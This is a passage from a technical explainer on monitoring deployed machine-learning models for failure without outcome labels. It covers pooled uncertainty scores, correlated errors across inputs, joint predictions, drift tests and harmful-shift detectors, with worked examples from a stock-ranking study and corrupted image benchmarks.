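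The formula also applies to pooled scores. Sanderink's stock ranker covered about 84 stocks on an average day. If their uncertainty scores had a correlation of 0.1 within a regime, the average score would be as precise as the average of 9 independent scores, and adding more stocks could never raise that number above 10. The calculation uses the correlation within a regime because movements that the scores share for reasons other than a regime change are noise to someone trying to detect one.

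Suppose a bad regime raises the average score by 1 point, while scores within a regime have a standard deviation of 5 points.

| Stocks | Noise in the average if scores are independent | Noise if their correlation is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.55 points | 1.66 points |
| 8,400 | 0.05 points | 1.58 points |

The one-point rise would be obvious across 8,400 stocks if their scores were independent, but the stock ranker's scores are correlated, so the rise is smaller than the ordinary daily noise. Sanderink calls this "double suppression": the rise is small because each stock's features look much the same in both regimes, and the noise stays large because the stocks are correlated. Adding more stocks solves neither problem if they are equally correlated with the existing ones.

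### Many inputs in one period do not replace many periods

Economists face the same problem when they study many households or firms in the same recession. *Cross-Section Regression with Common Shocks* (Andrews, 2005) shows that, under certain conditions, ordinary regression estimates are still correct in large samples and the usual significance tests work. Otherwise, the test statistics grow without limit as the sample grows, even when the hypothesis being tested is true.

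World B illustrates the bad case. Suppose a team tests the hypothesis that the long-run error rate is 10%, which is true, using one day's predictions and the standard error for independent predictions. By convention, a test statistic beyond about ±2 counts as evidence against the hypothesis.

| Predictions that day | Typical statistic on a good day | Typical statistic on a bad day |
|---|---|---|
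| 100 | −1.7 | 15 |
| 10,000 | −17 | 150 |

With 10,000 predictions, the test rejects the true hypothesis whichever kind of day it is, because the predictions give a very precise estimate of that day's error rate, which differs from the long-run rate. Comparing two kinds of input on the same day can still be safe, because a shock that affects both equally doesn't change the difference between them.

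Hahn, Kuersteiner and Mazzocco (2015), in *Estimation with Aggregate Shocks*, show that data from a single period can also misstate the size of a risk. In their example, households divide their income between a safe asset and a risky one. The return on the risky asset is the sum of a shock common to all households and a separate shock for each. Households consider both shocks when deciding how much to invest. An economist who observes many households in one period sees only the differences between them, so the asset appears safer than it is. The households' caution then looks like an unusually strong dislike of risk.

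In this example, the estimate of risk aversion is too high on average by a factor of

1 + (variance of the common shock / variance of the separate shocks).

If the two variances are equal, the estimate is twice the true value on average, and observing more households doesn't help. In a simulation of a more complex economy, Hahn and colleagues found that ignoring common shocks produced estimates of risk aversion five to six times the true value.

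A common remedy is to add a separate constant for each period, known as a time dummy. This does not remove the error in the household example, because the constant absorbs only the shock that occurred, and one shock is not enough to estimate how large such shocks usually are. Hahn and colleagues describe an exception for firms' production functions, where time dummies suffice if the economist also lets the relation between investment, capital and productivity differ from period to period. This works because the quantities of interest do not depend on how much the common shocks vary. Since the intraclass correlation does depend on that variation, estimating it requires data from many periods.

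Their general solution is to combine detailed data on many units with a long time series of aggregate data. The two sources need not cover the same periods. A hospital might have individual outcomes for one month's scans, but only monthly error totals for the past ten years. It could use the totals to estimate how much the error rate varies between months, and the detailed data to learn which scans are difficult. This assumes that the model and the way the hospital counts errors stayed much the same over those ten years.

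### Disagreement between forecasters

Economists often measure uncertainty by how much forecasters disagree. The outlook for inflation seems more certain when all the forecasts are about 2% than when they range from 0% to 6%. But an unforeseen oil crisis makes all the forecasts wrong in the same direction, and the disagreement between them does not measure this shared error.

Suppose each forecaster's error is the sum of a common part, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and an independent part of the forecaster's own, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The common part is the same for everyone, so it cancels when one compares the forecasts:

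- The forecasts differ from one another with a standard deviation of 1 point.
- A single forecaster's error has a standard deviation of √(2² + 1²) = 2.2 points.
- The average of 100 forecasts still has an error with a standard deviation of 2.0 points.

In this case, disagreement captures only a fifth of the variance of a single forecaster's error. It measures uncertainty well only when common shocks are small compared with the forecasters' own errors. To include the common shocks, one can estimate their usual variance as the variance of the average forecast's past errors and add it to the current disagreement. The sum is about right over many years, but it would not have been higher just before the oil crisis.

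The same calculation applies to an ensemble of models trained on the same data. Training more members gives a more precise estimate of how much they disagree, but their disagreement still doesn't measure the errors they share.

### Predicting many inputs together

Developers can also account for shared error in the predictions. A marginal prediction gives probabilities for the possible outcomes of one input. A joint prediction gives a probability for every combination of outcomes for several inputs, such as the pairs of labels for the rabbit-or-duck drawing.

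The difference can become very large with more inputs. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares a coin that has a two-thirds chance of heads on each toss with one that always lands on the same side, which has a two-thirds chance of being heads. Both coins have a one-third chance of tails on any single toss, but the chance of ten tails in a row is about 1 in 59,000 for the first coin and 1 in 3 for the second.

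In another of their examples, a service recommends two films to a new user and wants the user to enjoy at least one. The user belongs to one of two equally likely types. One type loves film 1 and dislikes film 2, and the other type has the opposite preferences, so each film has a 50% chance of success. Films 3 and 4 each have a 62% chance. Recommending 3 and 4, the best individual films, leaves about a 13% chance that the user enjoys neither, while recommending 1 and 2 is almost certain to succeed. Similarly, a hospital may get a better backup from a slightly less accurate model that fails on different days from its main model.

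A simple way to make joint predictions is to add a latent variable, *z*, which stands for the unobserved shared cause. The model predicts each outcome separately for a given *z*, multiplies the probabilities, and then averages the result over the possible values of *z*:

P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ) = average over *z* of [P(*y*₁ given *x*₁ and *z*) × … × P(*y*ₙ given *x*ₙ and *z*)]

In world B, *z* is the kind of day. The chance that two given predictions are both wrong is 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25%. Multiplying their marginal error probabilities, which are 10% each, gives only 1%.

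Osband and colleagues' epinet is a small network that adds such a variable to an existing neural network. It receives a random *z* along with some of the main network's internal signals, and adjusts the main network's output. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the epinet hardly changed the quality of single predictions, but it improved joint predictions enough to beat those of an ensemble of 100 networks. The main network and epinet together had fewer parameters than two of the ensemble's networks. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) similarly found clear differences between methods when it scored ten predictions together.

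These results don't show that an epinet would find the good and bad days of world B. Its *z* represents what the model has not learned about a fixed relation between inputs and labels. That uncertainty disappears with enough data, but bad days keep occurring however much data the model has seen. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) notes that the usual training objective scores predictions one at a time and only encourages the network to become more certain near its training data. Much of the quality of the joint predictions therefore comes from the network's design, especially a fixed, untrained component that makes its outputs vary with *z*. To represent shared failures, a model needs one *z* per period, shared by all inputs from that period, and its developers need to fit the model to whole periods.

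Another way to measure shared error is to have a sequence model simulate one outcome, add it to the data, and then simulate the next. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) explains that predicting only one step ahead doesn't adequately separate ignorance from noise. Over many simulated steps, the noise averages out, and the remaining variation between simulations reflects ignorance. If a model simulated world B well, some simulated days would end with about 5 errors and others with about 55.

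### Testing joint predictions

The usual score for a joint prediction is the joint log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the prediction assigned to the combination of outcomes that occurred. A lower loss is better. In world B, the expected loss for a day's 100 predictions is 32.5 for a model that treats errors as independent, and about 25.1 for a model that accounts for how often bad days occur but not for which days are bad. The two models score equally well when each prediction is scored separately.

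The predictions scored together must come from the same period. If a team shuffles its data and scores predictions from 100 different days together, the errors in world B are independent, and the model that ignores bad days gets the better score. Standard benchmarks don't address this because they were built to test what a model knows about a fixed relation. For example, *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) proposes scoring many predictions at random pairs of inputs, because joint scores become less informative when inputs are complex and a random sample contains few similar ones. This method isn't meant to find errors that share a date.

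A simpler test is to predict a total and compare it with what happened. Weather forecasters do this for whole regions. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) evaluates forecasts of averages and maximums over areas from 120 to 3,828 kilometres across, and points out that optimising the forecast for each location separately is not enough to optimise these regional forecasts when the locations depend on one another. For a classifier, a team can forecast a range that should contain the day's error count on 95% of days, then check whether it does.

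### What a joint prediction can and cannot provide

A good joint prediction gives a calibrated probability that a bad day will occur, which is enough for many decisions. For example, a team that can correct 20 errors a day would have about 35 too many on a typical bad day in world B, or 3.5 per day averaged over all days. The team can use these figures to decide whether to pay for extra staff on call.

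Wen and colleagues also prove a limit on the reward lost in such decisions. If rewards range from 0 to 1, choosing the action that looks best under the joint prediction lowers expected reward by at most √(2*k*), where *k* is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the prediction is from the ideal one. A divergence of 0.005, for example, limits the loss to 0.1. But the ideal prediction here is the best one possible with the same training data and inputs, so if those contain no clue to the kind of day, the ideal prediction won't reflect it either.

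So each morning, the joint prediction for world B gives a 10% chance of a bad day, even on days that turn out to be bad. This probability can change during the day if outcomes arrive. If three of the first five predictions are wrong, it rises to about 97%.

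## Testing whether pooled scores carry a warning

The bound on score-based detectors limits how well any pooled score can perform. A team can use its records of past scores and outcomes to measure how well a particular score performs.

### Periods as the unit of the test

The test has four steps:

1. Divide the records into periods, such as days.
2. Label each period good or bad by how well the model did in it.
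3. Pool the scores of each period into one number, such as their mean.
4. Compute the AUROC over periods.

Suppose the mean score was 18%, 20% and 21% on three good days and 19% and 23% on two bad ones. The bad day has the higher mean in four of the six possible pairs of a bad day and a good day, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67.

Before looking at the result, a team should choose the summary statistic, the label and whether high or low scores count as the warning. A team that tries the mean, the median, the spread and several percentiles will sometimes find one that looks useful only by chance. Deciding afterwards that low scores were the warning also turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7.

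The precision of the result depends on the number of independent periods. With equal numbers of good and bad periods, the following numbers put an AUROC two standard errors above 0.5:

| AUROC in the test | Independent periods needed of each kind |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 8 |
| 0.7 | about 17 |
| 0.6 | about 67 |
| 0.55 | about 267 |

Periods often overlap, and overlapping periods provide less information than the same number of separate ones. If a forecast covers the next 20 trading days, forecasts made on consecutive days share 19 of those days, so their outcomes are nearly the same. Dividing the number of days by 20 roughly corrects for this overlap.

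### The stocks, the ranker and the error predictor

The most detailed test of this kind uses the stock ranker from the earlier sections. Sanderink chose up to 100 US companies linked to AI, in ten groups ranging from chip makers to digital health. The data run from February 2016 to February 2025. The ranking includes a stock on a given date only if its price is above $5 and its daily trading volume averages at least $1 million. Sanderink chose the companies when it was already clear which ones had gained from the AI boom, so the simulated profits are probably too high.

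The ranker uses gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. It predicts how much a stock will gain or lose over the next 20 trading days relative to QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index. Sanderink refitted it every month, 109 times in all, leaving 90 trading days between the training data and the month to be predicted. The earlier paper lists seven input features, while the later one lists 39 for the same ranker.

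The error predictor is a smaller model of the same type, with 50 trees at most three levels deep. Sanderink tuned the models and set the thresholds on data up to the end of 2023. The 14 months from January 2024 were kept as a holdout, to be evaluated once with every setting frozen. According to the later paper, however, Sanderink already knew what kind of failure occurs in the holdout when developing the method. The ranker lost most of its skill in that period, which makes it a natural test of whether the scores gave a warning.

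### Good at ranking stocks, poor at ranking days

The score predicted errors on single stocks, its intended use, better in the holdout than in the years up to 2023. Its correlation with the realised errors rose from 0.142 to 0.192. A stock's recent volatility, the obvious alternative score, had a correlation of only 0.010 with the errors in the holdout. The score was still only modestly useful for single stocks. Sanderink's *When Alpha Breaks* reports an AUROC of 0.583 for telling stocks with above-median errors from the rest.

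The average score did not reveal the failure. It was 0.259 during the 2024 crisis and 0.271 at other times, whereas a warning would have been a higher score during the crisis. Sanderink found the difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The single-day tests cover 1,865 trading days from December 2016 to May 2024. The later paper uses two labels. The first marks whether today's ranking will correlate negatively with returns over the next 20 trading days. The second is based on the latest ranking whose outcome is already known, which is about a month old. A warning about today's predictions has to pass the test with the first label.

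| Pooled score | Label | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 90th percentile or spread | Today's ranking | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| Mean | Today's ranking | 0.554 |
| Mean | Ranking made five trading days later | about 0.55 |
| Mean | Latest matured ranking | 0.526 |

The earlier paper used only the matured label and did not test the mean. It reports about 0.50 for the median, the 90th percentile and the spread, so the two papers agree where they overlap. Sanderink also repeated the analysis with a second ranker and found the same pattern.

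Whether 0.554 is distinguishable from chance depends on how many independent observations the test has. About a third of the days were bad. If all 1,865 days were independent, the standard error would be about 0.014, and the result would be almost four standard errors above chance. But dividing by 20 leaves only about 93 independent periods, which raises the standard error to about 0.064 and puts the result less than one standard error above chance. Treating each of the roughly 160,000 stock predictions as a separate observation would overstate the evidence even more than treating each day as one.

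### Why the average hardly moved

The earlier paper sorts the stocks into fifths by their score and gives the average error for each fifth. The error is the distance between predicted and actual rank on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Stocks, by score | Error through 2023 | Error in the holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Safest fifth | 0.265 | 0.253 |
| Second | 0.267 | 0.275 |
| Third | 0.297 | 0.308 |
| Fourth | 0.354 | 0.366 |
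| Riskiest fifth | 0.400 | 0.427 |
| Average of the five | 0.317 | 0.326 |
| Riskiest minus safest | 0.135 | 0.174 |

The gap in average error between the riskiest and safest fifths of stocks widened from 0.135 before the break to 0.174 after it, which is why the score ranked the stocks better after the break. The average error across all stocks rose by only 0.009, so the error predictor was not badly wrong about that average.

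As the earlier calculation for this ranker showed, the distance between predicted and actual rank barely grows when the ranker loses its skill. The distance averages one third for stocks in random order, so even a complete loss of skill would have raised the average of 0.317 by less than 0.017. That is smaller than the day-to-day variation from chance, which has a standard deviation of about 0.023 for 84 stocks in random order. Even an accurate pooled forecast of this distance is therefore a poor measure of the ranker's skill.

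The error predictor's features also make its pooled score less able to reveal a bad regime. Its most important feature is the stock's position in that day's ranking, because a stock at either end can be wrong by a larger distance than one in the middle. But every day's ranking has a top fifth, a bottom fifth and a middle. If the predictor gave 0.40 to stocks in the top and bottom fifths and 0.27 to the rest, the mean score would be 0.322 every day, in good regimes and bad.

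Only the other features can change the mean, and some of these describe the whole market. Sanderink also added the output of a hidden Markov model, which infers unobserved market states from market data. This changed the correlation between predicted and realised errors by less than 0.001. However, Sanderink defines that correlation within each day, so a feature that has the same value for every stock can hardly affect it. The experiment shows that market states don't help to rank stocks by risk. Testing whether they help to rank days would require comparing AUROC over days with and without them.

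### A single day is a noisy label

The AUROC of about 0.55 supports only limited conclusions, because a ranker with little skill still has many good days by luck, and a skilled one has many bad days. According to the earlier paper, 66% of all days were good, compared with 56% in the holdout. So about 33% of the days before 2024 were bad, and 44% of those after.

A perfect detector of the 2024 break would give an alarm on every day from January 2024 and on no day before. Over equal numbers of days from before and after the break, it would flag 57% of the bad days and 46% of the good ones, for an AUROC of just 0.56. In the actual test, only 84 of the 1,865 days came from the holdout, so the same detector would flag about 6% of the bad days and 4% of the good ones, for an AUROC of 0.51.

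Other signals gave similar results. The study's gate score, which uses past outcomes, reached an AUROC of only 0.507 against the label for today's ranking, so this test cannot distinguish a good regime detector from a useless one. The comparison of averages, 0.259 in the crisis and 0.271 outside it, is more informative about the 2024 break because it compares the whole failure with the rest of the record, but it covers only one event.

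Longer periods make the label less noisy because luck averages out, but they leave fewer periods to compare. Judging by the table of required periods, most teams will have too few bad months to detect a weak signal.

Whether there is a failure to detect also depends on how performance is measured. In Sanderink's simulation, the correlation across all stocks had almost vanished in the holdout, but a portfolio that bought the ten highest-ranked stocks and bet against the ten lowest still made money in 12 of the 14 months. Judged by these profits, there was hardly any failure in the holdout that a warning could have detected.

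### The best case for pooling

Pooled scores need no labels and are available at once, whereas the stock ranker's outcomes take 20 trading days to mature. They should also work well when the failure changes the inputs, the average score rises with the average error, and the scores are nearly independent within a period. Sanderink proves that under these conditions the average score approaches the true average error (apart from a constant) as the number of inputs grows. If good and bad regimes have clearly different average errors, the AUROC approaches 1.

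Sanderink tested this on CIFAR-10-C, which contains copies of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs altered by 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, at five strengths each. This gives 95 batches of 10,000 photographs. Sanderink trained an image classifier on clean photographs and an error predictor for it. The classifier was right on 94% of clean photographs. A batch counted as broken if the classifier's average loss, a penalty for giving the right label a low probability, was more than twice that on clean photographs. Of the 95 batches, 78 were broken.

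The mean score had an AUROC of 0.955 for finding the broken batches, and its rank correlation with the batches' average loss was 0.926. The score also worked well on single photographs. Its median correlation with the losses within a batch was 0.71, compared with about 0.19 for the stocks.

Averaging a simpler signal, a measure of how unusual each photograph was for the classifier given its training data, did slightly better, reaching 0.961. So the pooled error predictor may have detected little more than that the photographs looked strange. For the stock ranker, Sanderink added similar measures of novelty to the error predictor and found no improvement. Sanderink's explanation is that the stocks' features rarely differed much from those in the training data, which fits the view that the inputs contained little sign of the break. However, this test also compared stocks within a day.

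The 95 batches are less varied than their number suggests. They all show the same 10,000 photographs, only 17 of the batches were intact, and five strengths of blur are closely related. The result is convincing evidence that pooling can work, but weaker evidence of how often it works on failures nobody designed.

### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

Pooling has a longer history under another name. Researchers who want to know a classifier's accuracy on new data, but have no labels for them, have proposed several ways to compute an estimate from the classifier's outputs. Sanderink tested a set of these methods, which date from 2017 to 2023:

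- **Average confidence** takes the mean of the classifier's confidence in its answers. If it is 85% confident on average, the estimated accuracy is 85%.
- **Difference of confidences** starts from the known accuracy on old data and subtracts the fall in average confidence. If accuracy was 94% and the average confidence has fallen from 97% to 80%, the estimate is 77%.
- **Average thresholded confidence**, from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, first finds a threshold on labelled old data. If the classifier was right on 90% of them, the threshold is the confidence that 90% of them exceeded. If only 75% of the new inputs exceed it, the estimate is 75%.
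- **Two-model disagreement** runs two separately trained classifiers on the same inputs and uses the share on which they differ as an estimate of the error rate.

On the corrupted photographs, all of these methods separated batches by accuracy with an AUROC of at least 0.998. The pooled error predictor reached 0.982 on the same label, so methods that need no error predictor did at least as well. The predictor's AUROC of 0.955 was for a different label, based on loss.

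All three methods put the batches in almost the right order, so they could have a high AUROC even though their accuracy estimates were off. Average confidence missed the true accuracy by a mean of 23 percentage points because the classifier was overconfident on corrupted photographs. Difference of confidences missed by 18 points and thresholded confidence by 6. The ranking is good enough for an alarm if the team can set a sensible threshold, but the estimated accuracy would mislead anyone who took it at face value.

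Sanderink also adapted four of the methods to the stock ranker. Over the 1,865 days, their AUROC for identifying bad days ranged from 0.435 to 0.527. The confidence-based versions define a stock's confidence as one minus the percentile of its uncertainty score. If the percentiles are computed within each day, average confidence is nearly the same every day by construction, so near-chance results would be expected.

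### Tests with simulated shifts

Pooling also did well in earlier tests on tabular data, and those tests too relied on changed inputs. Elder, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance*, averaged the confidence of a classifier's predictions to estimate its accuracy, then trained a second model to put a margin of error around the estimate. Each training example for the second model was a whole scenario, with a classifier, its old data and a batch of new data. The unit is therefore the batch, as a test for shared failure requires, but training the second model takes hundreds of batches.

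Elder and colleagues simulated data shifts using 15 public datasets. For example, they could split a bank's customers by age, train a classifier mostly on the younger ones and apply it mostly to the older ones. They made 300 scenarios for most datasets, with shifts ranging from none to complete separation of the two groups. They tested the method on each dataset after training it on the others. Its margins were better than those of every simpler method they tried.

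The most useful information for setting the margins came from models trained to tell the old data from the new. If such a model can tell them apart, the inputs have changed and the accuracy estimate is less reliable. But if the right answers change while the inputs stay the same, the model can't detect the change, and the margin stays narrow even though the estimate is wrong. Elder and colleagues simulated only input shifts, partly because tabular data with enough natural drift are hard to obtain.

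In *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap*, Mougan and Nielsen (2022) argue for pooled uncertainty over ordinary drift tests. A drift test can raise an alarm when there is a change in a feature the model ignores, even though the model works as well as before. An uncertainty score should react only to changes that affect the model.

They compute their score with the bootstrap, drawing many random samples from the training data with replacement and fitting a model to each. The more these models' predictions differ for a new input, the wider its prediction interval. The interval also allows for noise, but by the same amount for every input. The average width can therefore rise only when the models disagree more, as they tend to do far from the training data.

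To test the score, Mougan and Nielsen sorted each dataset by one feature, cut it into three equal parts and trained on the middle one. They report that the score followed the model's actual error across all three parts more closely than earlier monitoring methods did. The outer parts contain values of the sorted feature that the model has never seen, so the inputs give a strong clue that the data has changed. The test suits a model applied to new kinds of customers, but it does not show what would happen if the same customers began to behave differently.

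### The same photographs with permuted labels

Sanderink also ran the opposite experiment, keeping the 10,000 clean photographs unchanged and shuffling their labels in 95 different ways. The classifier's average loss ranged from 0.46 to 16.3 across these versions. Every method that used only the photographs had an AUROC of exactly 0.500, compared with 1 for a signal that used the true errors.

As Sanderink acknowledges, no other result was possible, because each method always gives identical photographs the same pooled score. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about how often real failures leave the inputs unchanged.

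It is also unclear from the photographs alone why pooling failed on the stocks, because the two cases differ in the number of inputs (10,000 photographs against about 84 stocks), how strongly the inputs depend on one another, the kind of shift, and the accuracy of the scores on single inputs. One could separate these causes by drawing random sets of 84 photographs from each batch and repeating the test. If the AUROC stayed high, the small number of stocks could not be the main problem. Sanderink leaves this experiment to future work.

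### The 84 days on which pooling seemed to work

From January to May 2024, the part of the holdout that the pooled tests cover, the mean stock score had an AUROC of 0.750 for bad days. This is the best result for pooling in the stock study, and it comes from the period in which the ranker failed. Sanderink attributes the result to inputs that changed along with the relation between inputs and returns.

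That explanation is plausible, since the two often change together, but 84 days of data are too few to test it well. They contain only about four independent 20-day periods. If two of those periods are good and two are bad, a useless signal has a one in three chance of reaching an AUROC of 0.75 or more. The result also depends on the label. For the latest matured ranking, the AUROC over the same 84 days was 0.427, slightly worse than guessing.

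Even if the 0.750 is real, the score may not have produced a usable alarm. The 0.750 comes from comparing days within those five months, whereas the averages of 0.259 and 0.271 are for comparing the crisis with the rest of the record. A score can be higher on the worst days of a crisis than on its better days and still be no higher than in an ordinary year. An operator who had set the alarm threshold using earlier years would then have seen nothing unusual.

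### How to read a test result

An AUROC over periods means little without the number of independent periods, the label and the kind of failure behind it.

| Result of the test | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| High over many independent periods, with several kinds of real failure | The pooled score can serve as an alarm for failures of those kinds. |
| High, but only under simulated input shifts | The score responds to changed inputs. Its response to concept shift is unknown. |
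| High in one short stretch | This may be luck and needs a test on later data. |
| Near 0.5, and no other signal does better | The label may be too noisy, or the periods too few, to judge any signal. |
| Near 0.5, while another signal does clearly better on the same periods and label | The pooled score misses failures that the other signal can detect. |
| Clearly below 0.5 | Scores may fall when the model fails. The reversed signal needs a test on new data. |
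| Exactly 0.5, with the same pooled score in every period | The inputs or the scores did not change, so the test reveals nothing about other failures. |

A team should also compare the pooled score with a simpler signal, such as the distance of the inputs from the training data. On the corrupted photographs, that distance alone would have been enough.

A team with too few bad periods to test against can still check whether its pooled score responds to a failure it creates on purpose. A hospital could blur a batch of old scans, confirm that the model makes more errors on them, and see whether the average score rises. If it doesn't, the score probably won't reveal a dirty lens either. A rise would mean the hospital can use the score to detect blur, but it would be no evidence that the score also rises when a disease begins to look different on scans of the usual quality.

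## Signals that need no outcomes: input drift, outside indicators and disagreement between models

Before outcomes arrive, a team can monitor more than pooled uncertainty scores. It can also track the inputs, indicators from outside the model such as market volatility, and disagreement between several models. Every signal computed from the inputs alone misses failures that leave the inputs unchanged. The signals differ in which other failures they catch and in how often they give false alarms.

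### Testing a batch of inputs for drift

A two-sample test compares recent inputs with a reference batch, usually from the training period, and gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Suppose 20% of a hospital's reference scans were hard to read and 30% of this month's are. With 100 scans in each batch, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten, so the evidence for a change is weak. With 1,000 scans in each, chance would almost never produce such a gap.

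For a numerical feature such as age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the shares of earlier and recent patients below each age and uses the largest gap. For images and other complex inputs, a team can train a classifier to tell earlier inputs from recent ones. If the classifier does clearly better than guessing on examples it has not seen, the inputs have changed.

The population stability index (PSI) measures the size of a change. It sorts the inputs into bins and adds up one term per bin:

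PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The share of easy scans fell from 80% to 70% and the share of hard scans rose from 20% to 30%, so the PSI is −0.1 × ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.013 + 0.041 = 0.054. The thresholds for acting on PSI are conventions. Sanderink reviews whether to retrain the stock ranker when any feature's PSI exceeds 0.20, and treats a value above 0.50 as critical.

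Neither a test nor the PSI can tell a harmful change from a harmless one. Suppose the hospital's model is wrong on 5% of easy scans and 25% of hard ones:

| | Reference | More easy scans | More hard scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy / hard scans | 80% / 20% | 90% / 10% | 70% / 30% |
| PSI | 0 | 0.081 | 0.054 |
| Model's error rate | 9% | 7% | 11% |

The change that helps the model has the larger PSI. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) makes the same criticism of tests on single features.

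Significance tests flag more harmless changes as batches grow. With 100,000 inputs in each batch, a rise from 50% to 51% in some feature is more than four standard errors, even if it makes no difference to the model. The PSI for that change is only 0.0004, but sampling noise raises the PSI in small batches. With ten bins and 100 independent inputs, it averages about 0.09 when nothing has changed.

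Monitoring many features produces more false alarms. If a team tests 39 independent features at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 86%. Testing each feature at about 0.13% brings that chance back to 5%, but makes real drift harder to detect. Tests on single features also miss changes that affect only the correlations between features, as when stocks begin to move together.

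Drift alarms can still coincide with poor performance. On 13 March 2026, during a live trial of the stock ranker, the PSI reached 1.93 for recent volatility and 1.85 for trading volume. The ranker's average correlation with returns that quarter was about −0.145, so it ranked stocks worse than a random order would. One such episode isn't enough to estimate how often PSI alarms are correct.

### Methods that look for harmful drift

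In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed testing whether the model's error has risen, rather than whether the data have changed. Their test needs the true outcomes. Later methods use an estimate instead, and each relies on an assumption about how that estimate behaves after a shift.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, use an error predictor, but count how many predicted errors are high instead of averaging them all. They use labelled data to choose a threshold for the predicted error above which most inputs have large actual errors. The method raises an alarm when the share of new inputs above the threshold has risen by more than chance can explain. Its statistical limits account for repeated checking, so a team can check after every input without accumulating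 false alarms.

This guarantee assumes that false flags (inputs above the threshold whose true error is small) don't become more common after the shift. It covers false alarms but not missed failures, so a strict concept shift can still go unnoticed.

Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on US census data. For each state and Puerto Rico, they trained a classifier on data from 2014 to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then applied it to the other places over five years. The method detected 48% of the shifts that raised the classifier's error, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Detection came on average about 430 people after the shift began. Averaging the error predictor's forecasts detected 1% of the shifts. Some of the missed shifts may have been unimportant, since even a small rise in error counted as harmful.

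On artificial shifts in four other datasets, counting high forecasts detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the forecasts detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The error predictors explained only about 10% to 26% of the variation in errors, so a weak predictor can be enough when the shift brings in more inputs of a kind for which it already predicts large errors.

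*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) describes a test whose starting assumption is that accuracy has fallen by more than an allowed margin. The filter calls the model "suitable" only if the data rule this out, and otherwise returns "inconclusive". An ordinary test starts from the assumption that the model still works, so it usually raises no alarm when a batch is too small. The filter combines 12 measures of the classifier's output, such as its highest probability, to estimate the chance that each answer is right. It then compares the average for the new batch with the average for a labelled test set.

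The largest experiment used satellite photographs, including some from periods and regions outside the training data. Accuracy fell by more than 3 percentage points in about 8,400 of nearly 29,000 comparisons, and the filter never classified the model as suitable in any of those 8,400. It occasionally did so when accuracy fell by less. However, the comparisons reuse the same 46 batches of photographs and three classifiers, so they provide far less independent evidence than their number suggests.

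The filter assumes that its accuracy estimate is right on average for the new data. Suppose the estimate is correct on the test set but 5 points too high on the new batch. A team that tolerates a 3-point fall in accuracy would then have to require an estimate for the batch at least 2 points above the test-set estimate. Pouget and colleagues recommend measuring this error on a small labelled sample of new data, though their main experiments don't correct for it. They designed the filter only for input shifts.

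A third method, D3M, relies on the fact that models can fit the same training data equally well and still give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, draw many variants of a network's last layer and find the one that disagrees with the network most often on a batch. D3M raises an alarm if this highest disagreement rate exceeds those of 90% of ordinary batches, so about one ordinary batch in ten triggers a false alarm.

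They compared D3M with other methods on three shifts known to harm the model. These are the detection rates for batches of 50 inputs, where a useless method would score about 0.10:

| Method | Newly collected photographs | Tissue images from other hospitals | Heart patients at other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the classifier's outputs | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Classifier trained to tell old inputs from new | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
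| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| D3M | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.69 |

The new photographs differed only subtly from the old ones. The two drift tests did no better than chance on them, while both disagreement methods caught most batches. The heart patients were easier to recognise as new, and a plain drift test did best on them. D3M's results for these patients varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33. D3M's advantage over Detectron is practical, since it needs neither the training data nor any retraining once the model is in use.

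Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M in a case where no alarm was needed. A model trained to predict deaths within 14 days, using hospital records from before 2018, lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M seldom raised an alarm.

The theory behind D3M assumes that the right answer for each input stays the same. Suppose the network could also represent a model that is always right. If the deployed model's error rises, that perfect model fits the old data and disagrees with the deployed one more on the new inputs than on the old ones. However, more disagreement does not imply more error. The proof that it does requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. No real shift can meet this condition, because no event's probability can change by more than that distance. Disagreement can therefore rise while the model works as well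 as before, and only tests can show how often that happens.

### Indicators from outside the model

An outside indicator describes the conditions in which a model is used, such as the number of COVID-19 patients in a hospital. If it isn't already among the model's inputs, the limit on input-based signals doesn't apply to it. But it can reveal only causes of failure that someone thought to record, and it gives a false alarm whenever conditions change without harming the model's performance.

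In finance, the usual indicator is the VIX, which measures the volatility that option prices imply for the US stock market over the next 30 days. Sanderink ranked each day's VIX within the past year and tested whether a low value indicated a good day for the stock ranker, judged by the latest matured ranking. The AUROC was 0.449 (95% interval 0.381 to 0.510), so the index was no better than guessing. The market's actual volatility over the past 21 trading days did slightly better (0.596).

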